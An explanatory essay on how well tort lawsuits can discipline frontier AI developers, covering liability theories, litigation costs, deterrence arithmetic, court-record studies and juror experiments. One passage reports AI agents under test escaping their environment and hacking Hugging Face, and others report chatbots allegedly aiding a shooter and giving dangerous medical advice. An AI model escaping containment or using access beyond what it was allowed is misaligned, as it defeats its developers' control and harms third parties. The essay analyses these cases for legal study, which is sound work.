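# How well private lawsuits can discipline very large AI developers

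## How a private lawsuit is meant to restrain a company

A private lawsuit is a case that an injured person, rather than a public official, brings in civil court. Most suits over injuries rest on tort law, the rules for civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In the United States, judges made most of these rules case by case, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change them by statute. People who believe an AI system hurt them have begun suing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, under tort law. By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and other harms that claimants blame on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

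Some lawyers and scholars want these suits to do more than pay the injured. They hope a company that expects to pay for injuries will take more care to avoid them. Congress has moved slowly on AI, and Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) are more guarded in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They think tort law can fill part of the gap until regulation arrives and support it afterwards, but they would probably pick regulation if they had to choose.

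### What a claimant must show

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs). His allegations make a good example because a dispute like this involves every part of a tort claim.

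The default rule is negligence, under which a company is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Duty is a question of law, so a judge decides it. Everyone owes reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues see no reason why AI developers would be exempt. The parties in the pastor's case would argue over how far that duty extends, for instance whether it covers health advice that a general-purpose chatbot gives to an adult who asked for it.

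Breach is a question of fact, which a jury normally decides. In the case against OpenAI, jurors would consider whether the company tested the model's medical answers and trained the model to send people with alarming symptoms to a doctor. Jurors hear experts and look at what the rest of the industry does, so a company that skipped a safety practice its competitors follow is harder to defend. Breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred is also powerful evidence of breach, and some courts treat it as conclusive. That may be part of why the pastor also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, an allegation reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

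To prove causation, the pastor would need to show that a better answer would have sent him to a doctor sooner, and that the earlier visit would have been in time to prevent his injury. Damage would be easy to prove because the injury is physical and serious, and has brought bills, lost earnings and pain.

Under strict liability he would have to prove causation and damage, but not breach. The company would owe him compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, wants them to add the training and deployment of advanced AI to the list, as he explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. That looks unlikely under current law. A chatbot that answers health questions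 bears little resemblance to the activities on the list, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect courts to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

Products liability is a separate body of rules for sellers of defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict and negligence-like standards that differs from state to state, though lawyers often call it simply strict. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, a 2026 set of slides from George Mason University, divides the claims into manufacturing defects, design defects, and missing or ineffective warnings. A manufacturing defect affects individual units, so it fits poorly with software that every user shares. The pastor's better arguments would be that a safer design of ChatGPT was feasible, or that OpenAI did not warn him clearly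 enough that its medical answers could be wrong. These arguments focus on the product rather than the company's conduct. They depend on a court accepting that a chatbot is a "product", and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually did not treat software as one unless it came inside a physical object.

A claimant does not have to choose among these theories at the start. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, and their *First Amended Complaint* pleads both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. Because one theory is enough to win, pleading several protects the claimant if a judge rejects some of them, but it does not multiply the compensation.

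### The stages of a suit and what each side pays

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. A developer pays its law firm by the hour. An injured person can seldom afford to, so the claimant's lawyer usually works for a contingency fee, which is a share of any money recovered, often about a third. The lawyer also tends to advance the expenses, and earns no fee if the client loses. In practice, a case can therefore start only if a law firm considers it a worthwhile investment.

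The suit begins with a complaint, a document that sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The court fee is a few hundred dollars. The main expense on the claimant's side is the time the lawyer spends reading medical records and chat logs and deciding whether the case is worth taking.

Next the developer will usually file a motion to dismiss (in California state courts the equivalent is a "demurrer"). The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would give any remedy for them. OpenAI filed one against a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. At this stage both sides pay mostly for legal research and writing.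 A successful motion is the cheapest way for a developer to end the case, and it means the claimant's lawyers never see the company's files.

If the motion fails, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and the case becomes expensive. A company ordinarily pays to search its own records. For a frontier developer, that could mean years of internal messages, test results and conversation logs, which lawyers review before handing them over. The claimant has fewer records to produce but needs experts. The pastor would want a lung specialist and someone who can explain to a jury how a developer trains and tests a language model. His lawyer pays them as the case goes along and may never recover the money. The pastor also loses some privacy, because the company can ask for his medical history and his conversations with the chatbot.

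After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, though the defendant does so most often. The judge looks at the evidence and ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. By then the claimant's lawyer has spent most of what it costs to take a case through trial, and can lose all of that money without reaching one.

The parties can settle at any of these points. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement because litigation is so slow and expensive for both sides. If the pastor settled for $3 million, he would keep $1.7 million after a one-third legal fee and $300,000 in expenses. OpenAI would pay the $3 million plus its own defense costs.

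At trial, the jury decides whether the developer breached its duty, whether the breach caused the injury, and how much compensation the developer owes. Jurors can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. As Weil explains on AXRP, current law allows these only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to compensatory damages. Each side pays a team of lawyers for days or weeks of hearings and pays its experts to testify.

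The loser can appeal. Appellate judges look for legal errors and take no new evidence, so an appeal costs less than a trial, but it takes time. A developer that appeals a verdict usually has to post a bond to delay payment. Meanwhile, the claimant waits and the claimant's lawyer keeps working unpaid. A tort case often takes several years from filing to final judgment, and some have taken decades.

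### Discipline, compensation and exposure

A suit can do several useful things that people tend to run together. If OpenAI pays the pastor's hospital bills, he has compensation. If discovery turns up an internal test in which the model gave bad medical answers, and the test becomes public, the suit has exposed a fact. Discipline is something else: a change in the care that a company takes before harm occurs. In this example it would mean that OpenAI makes ChatGPT safer on health questions because it expects to pay for injuries if it does not. (Economists and lawyers call the effect of expected liability on care "deterrence".)

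Compensation and discipline don't always occur together. A company may compensate every victim in full and change nothing because it has calculated that paying is cheaper than prevention. Or a claimant may lose in court after obtaining documents that alarm customers and regulators, who then discipline the company themselves. Discipline may also leave no trace in any court record, since in the best case the injury never happens, so it is much harder to measure than verdicts or settlement sums.

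### When a precaution pays

The economic argument starts from harm that falls on someone other than the company. Weil argues that when a developer sells a risky system to a willing customer, the price does not reflect the danger to third parties. The pastor was a user rather than a third party, but much the same applies if users cannot judge the risk well enough to pay less for a dangerous chatbot. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm. Weil thinks its main advantage over detailed regulation is that officials need not know which precautions work, because the developer, who knows more, has a reason to find out.

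How strong that reason is depends on a comparison. A developer that cares only about money buys a precaution when

*C* < *e* × Δ*p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if the accident happens, Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of the accident, and *e* is the share of such losses that the developer ends up paying for.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million loss by five percentage points. It spares society an expected 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, so it is worth buying. The developer itself saves *e* × $5 million, which exceeds the $2 million cost only if *e* is above 0.4. It would therefore buy the precaution if *e* were 1, but not if *e* were 0.1, because it would then save only $0.5 million.

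Moderate shortfalls at each stage are enough to reduce *e* to one in ten. Suppose that victims with 40% of the losses bring claims, that half of those claims (by value) lead to any payment, and that the payments cover half of the loss. Then *e* is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. Some victims will not know that they have a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

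Other factors raise *e*. Legal fees and bad publicity cost a developer money even when the claimant gets nothing, so they can loosely be counted in *e* too. Punitive damages can make up for the victims who never sue: if one loss in ten leads to payment, awards of ten times the loss would, in theory, bring *e* back to 1. Erratic verdicts need not weaken the incentive much because, as Weil argues about juries, a company responds to the average award it expects, so random variation matters much less than consistent bias.

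The condition is the same under negligence and strict liability. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of the accident from 8% to 3%, and set *e* at 1. Under strict liability, the developer's expected bill falls from $8 million to $3 million, a saving of $5 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, while one that doesn't owes compensation only for accidents the precaution would have prevented, because the claimant has to prove causation. That compensation has an expected value of $5 million, so the precaution saves the same amount. But proving carelessness is expensive and uncertain, so *e* will tend to be lower under negligence. Strict liability also applies to choices that a jury would struggle to call careless, such as releasing a model now instead of waiting six months for better tools to inspect it, which is the kind of decision Weil most wants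 to influence.

A developer can also cut its expected bill by lowering *e* without reducing the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that fear of negligence suits could discourage companies from investigating or recording the risks of their models, since the records might later help a claimant. Lowering *e* this way saves the developer money just as making a safer product does. So the case for using private suits to discipline developers depends largely on what determines *e* and how much of it the developer can control.

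### The size of the defendants

OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic had $17 billion and ended the quarter with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The comparison is loose because the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $127.58 billion across its whole business, including search and advertising (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). At those rates, the $100 million loss in the example equals about 22 hours of OpenAI's revenue, 13 hours of Anthropic's and less than two hours of Alphabet's.

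Despite their revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Both still have ample money for lawyers. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

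The companies also grow quickly while lawsuits are pending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $13 billion in August 2025. By the end of November 2026 it was roughly $50 billion. Someone who sued OpenAI in August 2025 could easily still be in discovery at the end of November 2026, by which time its run rate had nearly quadrupled.

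The developer's wealth does not appear in the condition above, so the condition gives no reason to think that sums like these are too small to matter to such companies. A precaution that saves $5 million for $2 million is as worthwhile for Alphabet as for a corner shop. Wealth even helps in one respect, because a rich defendant can pay an ordinary judgment in full. Only the very largest harms would leave it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all that it owes. But wealth can weaken the restraint through its effect on *e*. A company with billions in hand can afford every motion and appeal. It is also a repeat player, in court often over similar matters, so it can plan across many cases, while the pastor has only his own.

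## Which injuries become claims that a court will hear

The example where *e* came to one in ten assumed that victims with 40% of the losses brought claims. There is no good measurement to replace that assumption for AI, but there is one for medicine. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues (1991) matched the records of about 30,000 hospital patients in New York with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers found 280 patients whom negligent care had injured, and only eight of them had filed a claim. When the sample was weighted to represent the whole state, the rate of claims among such patients was about 1.5%. Most of the claims in the sample concerned treatment in which the reviewers found no negligent injury.

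The 1.5% rate counts patients, not dollars. Badly hurt people are probably more likely to sue, so the share of losses that leads to a claim must be higher. Still, 40% looks high. If the share for AI were 1.5% and the rest of the example stayed the same, the $2 million precaution that prevents $5 million in losses to society would save the developer about $19,000.

### Noticing the injury and finding a lawyer

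Some injuries caused by AI are easier to trace than those caused by medical care, because a chatbot user usually has a transcript. The Florida pastor, for example, can reread the advice he says he followed. People hurt by someone else's use of a model don't have the transcript and may never learn that it exists.

The shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, is an exception because prosecutors in the criminal case read the accused student's chats. Few victims of a scam or a stolen password will have prosecutors do this. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the student on where and when he would find the most victims, and on guns and ammunition. He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026.

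Someone who does trace the harm then needs a lawyer willing to take the case for a share of the recovery. Suppose a lawyer would put $400,000 worth of time into it and advance $300,000 in expenses, which are repaid only from a recovery. With a one-third fee and a 60% chance of winning, the lawyer breaks even if a win brings in $2.6 million. With a 30% chance, it takes $6.1 million. Each legal doubt described below therefore raises the size of injury that a law firm will consider before any suit is filed, and the cases it excludes don't appear in court records.

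### What federal judges have written about

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) gives the best picture of which claims courts hear. Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the US government's public archive of official documents, for federal court opinions about AI and found 727 with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026.

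The team developed categories for the cases over five rounds of ten cases each, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. Two people checked the topic labels on 50 cases. Agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Yu and Hutson report topic shares as a percentage of 559 opinions in one place and of 469 in another. In 217 of the 559, AI was merely a tool in the litigation, as when a brief was full of invented citations. Their counts imply that the smaller base leaves out 90 of these. The last column leaves out all 217, which makes more sense here, and uses the remaining 342 disputes about AI itself.

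| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 | Share of 469 | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | 27.1% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.3% |

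The "harmful conduct" category covers tort, and it is small whichever total it is measured against. It also includes cases unlike the suits at issue here, such as criminal charges, a negligence claim against a railway that used AI to monitor its tracks, and a company's complaint that a client had used its AI service without paying. People affected by an AI system sued its owner in only 15 of the 38 opinions, and the owner may be a company such as Uber rather than a frontier developer.

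Individuals were the plaintiffs in 44% of the 342 disputes and corporations in 40%. Corporations were the defendants in 77%. Corporations mostly sued over intellectual property, often against a rival with its own AI product, while individuals relied most on consumer-protection law. About 23% of individuals' cases involved harmful-conduct claims.

Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 14.9% of incidents, but the nearest legal category accounted for only 4.7% of opinions. Intellectual property accounted for 28.8% of opinions, but the closest incident category accounted for only 0.2% of incidents. Another 26.4% of incidents fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which had no clear counterpart among the opinions. The researchers conclude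 that the cases that reach federal court depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. The database sorts incidents largely by what went wrong, while the court categories follow the legal claim. A lawsuit over a system failure that hurt someone would appear under harmful conduct, so "no counterpart" does not mean that nobody sued. One person also did all the matching between the two sets of categories.

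The opinions are also an incomplete record of litigation. A suit that settles early may never produce an opinion, while a long one can produce several. The study leaves out state courts, where the Raines and the pastor both sued. Its search would also miss an opinion in which the judge wrote "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". The record is changing quickly, too. Only 44 opinions concerned generative AI, and 25 of those were from 2025. The study is good evidence that federal judges have so far written little about physical injuries from AI, but it cannot be used to calculate a claiming rate.

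### Arbitration and standing

Even a claimant with a lawyer can be kept out of court by an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. Many consumer contracts contain one, and Yu and Hutson found that defendants repeatedly used them to move AI disputes out of court. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, for example, a man sued in 2023, saying that Bing's AI had confused him with a convicted criminal. A federal judge paused the case in October 2024 pending arbitration, according to a reference in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

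An arbitration clause ordinarily binds only people who agreed to it, so it is more likely to keep users like the pastor out of court than bystanders. Joshi is suing over someone else's conversations, and any terms the gunman accepted would not normally prevent her from going to court.

To sue in federal court, a claimant must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. State courts have their own standing rules, but a negligence claim requires damage in any court. People who are merely exposed to a danger have neither. If a developer recklessly releases a model and luck prevents an accident, usually nobody can sue. Yu and Hutson point out that this makes courts a reactive check, poorly placed to deal with near misses. The gap matters a good deal for discipline because a near miss is often as informative about a company's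 care as an accident is.

### Speech and Section 230

Some defenses can end a case no matter how badly the company behaved. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted content linked to the attackers. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims. Yu and Hutson stress that the court therefore never considered whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

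Frontier developers fit less easily within that statute than social networks do, because ChatGPT composes its own answers rather than passing on a user's post. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data or the prompt, but this argument is weak when the complaint is about advice that nobody else wrote.

The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle. American courts have generally refused to make publishers pay when a reader or viewer copies a crime from a book or film. In 1997 a federal appeals court did let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. Joshi has told the court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow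 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Judges have little precedent to follow so far, though in 2025 a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

### When the user is the one who does the harm

OpenAI answered Joshi's suit with a motion to dismiss that denies any duty to warn, Law360 reported. The general rule favors OpenAI, because people have no duty to protect strangers from a third person's crimes unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator. The best-known exception comes from California, whose Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist may have to take steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. In the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker had also used ChatGPT, OpenAI told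 the court that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's reporting.

But the rule covers people who stand by, and Joshi can argue that OpenAI did more than that. If ChatGPT helped the gunman choose a time and a weapon, the company's own product increased the danger, and the ordinary duty of reasonable care should apply. PBS reports that she says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know that police might need to investigate, which sounds like a duty to warn but is also a complaint about design. The judge's choice between those two readings could decide the motion.

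In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also wrote with van der Merwe, rejects the common industry view that developers should owe nothing when others misuse their models. But he thinks judges may be right to dismiss many misuse claims early, because models produce benefits the developer is never paid for. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would make its model refuse far too often, and the many people with innocent questions would lose out. He would still let courts hear claims about clearer failures, such as a company not installing readily available monitoring for signs of a user's distress.

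Causation is the next difficulty. Joshi must show that the shooting would not have happened as it did without ChatGPT. OpenAI can answer that any student could see when the student union was busy, and that anyone can find facts about ammunition online. She must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's carelessness, even though another person chose to commit the crime.

How foreseeable the harm was depends on how one describes it. OpenAI says it could not have known about this particular gunman and his plan. Joshi's argument is about shootings in general, and she said in a statement quoted by Fortune that OpenAI "knew this would happen" and that it had happened before. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the same split in the scholarship on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A developer cannot predict the particular path an agent will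 take, but some scholars argue that it is enough if failures of that general kind are foreseeable. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty but thinks it does not settle the harder question of how to divide fault between the developer and the user.

The Tumbler Ridge suits show how much the facts can complicate this. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss them in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has since said that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny. Those numbers are evidence of care, but a jury could ask why so many refusals did not lead the company to alert the police, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not see the danger.

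The Florida shooting may also reach a court through suits other than Joshi's. A survivor filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). The state of Florida had already sued in June. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* says the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, and of marketing ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers. A claim about misleading marketing does not depend on any duty to the people the gunman shot, so the state could still have a case if Joshi loses on the question of duty.

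### Losses that negligence law leaves out

All sides in the Florida case agree that the injuries were of a kind tort law protects against. Other AI harms don't meet even that requirement. Negligence law broadly covers bodily injury and property damage but gives much less protection against purely financial loss, emotional distress or loss of liberty. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gaps "remedial black holes".

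Ramakrishnan's main example is a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Even if the developer was careless in testing the model, the victim probably has no negligence claim against it, because there is no general duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and squawks about the markets. A listener who loses money on the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader. Most people would see a large difference between the parrot and the fraudulent model, but current doctrine does not distinguish between them. A child traumatized by a chatbot's sexual messages can face a similar problem if the injury is entirely emotional.

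He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He has some authority for this. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who had defrauded it, although the loss was purely financial. The argument seems stronger against a developer, because it made the agent rather than just hiring it. But no court has to extend the duty this way, and until one does, lawyers have to treat these cases as unlikely to succeed.

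In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Products liability fits this incident badly because OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents, and Ramakrishnan notes that this body of law doesn't cover models that escape from internal tests. A negligence claim is also doubtful. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without destroying anything, where the owner's only loss is the cost of investigating and improving security. He says tort law currently offers no remedy for that loss.

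An advocacy group, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI after the hack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the complaint in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

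LASST avoids the gaps in negligence law by relying on California's computer-crime statute, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. LASST also relies on a second statute, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The computer-crime statute covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. The statute also gives its civil remedy to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, so OpenAI will probably dispute whether a nonprofit can sue under it.

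Public officials may be better placed than private lawyers to act, because they can investigate without first finding an injured client whose damages would cover the legal fees. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

### Proving that the company was careless

A claimant who gets past the motion to dismiss has to prove breach. For an ordinary product, an expert can compare what the manufacturer did with what a careful one would have done. That comparison is harder for frontier AI developers because they have few settled practices, and Axios notes that the norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Also, only the developer has the evidence about how it trained and tested its model, at least until discovery.

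A claimant who has the documents still needs an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan thinks one may be hard to find because so many experts have ties to the companies. Former employees of frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. He supposes that many of them still hold shares or options in their old employers and have friends there. The organizations also rely on developers to voluntarily give them access to models, so an expert who testified against a developer might put a whole organization's work at risk. Academics have other reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

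Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and gives no count of experts who turned a claimant down. A few willing experts can serve many cases, and a specialist law firm can use the same one repeatedly. The shortage would hurt claimants most in the first cases and in those too small to cover a top expert's fee.

His remedy is a "malfunction doctrine". If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, that showing alone would be enough evidence of breach for the case to reach a jury. She would not need an expert on how the developer trained the model. The jury could still find for the company, which could present its own evidence of care. (He also mentions a stronger version, in which the company would have to prove that it was not negligent.)

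Courts already reason this way in other areas. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury can infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault in that case without examining the car's software.

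Defining a malfunction is hard when a model can talk about anything. Ramakrishnan offers two tests, which courts could use separately or together. One is whether the model did something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. The other is whether it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his family wants to kill him, would qualify.

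Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Inventing information looks like a malfunction, but even a good doctor can make a plausible misdiagnosis, so Ramakrishnan would not make the developer pay for one without proof of fault. Under this distinction, the pastor would want to show that ChatGPT's advice was obviously absurd, and OpenAI would want to show that it was a reasonable mistake.

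The doctrine would help Joshi less. It would fit if ChatGPT urged the gunman on, but if ChatGPT only answered a series of factual questions, she would have to argue that the pattern was so alarming that answering at all was a malfunction. The Hugging Face hack fits the first test almost perfectly, since a person who did the same could go to prison. But the doctrine only makes breach easier to prove, so the doubts about duty and financial loss would remain.

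Making breach easier to prove also has a drawback. A claimant who can simply point to the model's behavior has less reason to search the company's files for evidence of carelessness, which can embarrass the company into changing. Ramakrishnan takes this objection seriously but thinks it unfair to make a person with a strong claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He adds that claimants would search anyway, because evidence of bad conduct raises the damages. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of safety staff.

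### How jurors divide the blame

If a case reaches a jury, the jurors often have to divide the fault by percentage among everyone involved, including the victim. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when some jurors blame the AI system, which is not a legal person and cannot pay.

Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each of them two of four written scenarios. In one, a scammer clones a woman's voice to stage a fake kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from a chatbot. The other two involve a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deletes business files. Each participant divided the fault three times. The first time, they could assign it to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it, or the AI itself. The second time,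 they were told that the AI could not bear fault, so they divided it among the other three. The third time, they learned a legal rule for turning fault into money, and a calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI much more often when the researchers had written the company's conduct as a cause of the harm. Nearly four in ten responses blamed it in the leaked manuscript and deleted files scenarios, compared with fewer than one in ten in the weight-loss plan scenario.

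When the AI was no longer an option, the company often did not take on all of the AI's share of the fault. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of that share moved to the victim, the user or both. This comparison is harsh, because scaling up the remaining three shares proportionally also moves some fault to the victim. Measured against proportional scaling, the figure falls to 26 of 95 responses (27%).

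Three participants whose first answers on the leaked manuscript were the same illustrate the difference. Each gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows what their second answers would mean for a victim who lost $100,000, in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault and makes each defendant pay only its own share.

| Second answer (victim / company / user) | Owed to the victim in total | Owed by the company |
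|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim gets only the amount in the last column. That is also the amount that matters for discipline, and it falls by almost half from the first row to the last. In the few states that still deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, this victim would get nothing in any of the three cases.

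The experiment probably overstates the problem for a real trial. Participants judged short descriptions without deliberating or hearing from lawyers. A claimant's lawyer would tell jurors repeatedly that the AI's mistakes are the company's mistakes. Real jurors also would not start with a form that lists the AI as a possible culprit. In two of the scenarios, the researchers meant the company to have no causal role, so participants may have been right to shift fault to the user. But a company's lawyer can encourage the same shift by emphasizing what the user typed or what the victim ignored. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

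They recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under that rule, a victim can collect her full damages from any one defendant who is partly at fault, so the company in the last row would owe up to $75,000 instead of $30,000. Jurors might respond to such a rule by inventing some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, but the results of the third phase are somewhat reassuring. Among participants who learned a rule with a sharp cutoff of this kind, only 10 of 258 responses crossed the line that triggers it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But joint and several liability would not help a victim whom the jurors blame, and in 23 of the 97 responses participants shifted the AI's fault to the victim alone.

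## Why frequent litigants tend to win, and what court records show

Claimants who have a lawyer and a good legal theory still face an opponent that goes to court much more often than they do. Marc Galanter, then a law professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, argued in 1974 that this difference explains a good deal about who wins. His paper, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, starts from the people and examines what they can do with the rules, reversing legal scholars' usual approach of starting from the rules and studying their effects.

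Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, who take part in many similar cases, and one-shotters, who go to court only now and then. An insurance company is a repeat player, and someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter. Under Galanter's full definition, a repeat player must also have little at stake in any one case and enough resources to pursue its long-run interests. A homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting doesn't qualify, because he is in court constantly but gains almost nothing from it. A one-shotter's claim is either too large relative to his means to treat as routine, or too small to justify the cost of enforcing it. AI can produce both kinds of claim. Parents whose child has died have too much at stake to treat the suit as routine, while a user who loses $200 by following a chatbot's advice cannot sensibly pay a lawyer to recover it.

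Galanter called his argument speculative, and he had few figures to test it with. Most of the evidence came later.

### What a frequent litigant can do that a family cannot

Galanter listed nine advantages that frequent litigants have, some of which overlap. The Raines' suit against OpenAI over their son's death is a useful case for checking whether they apply.

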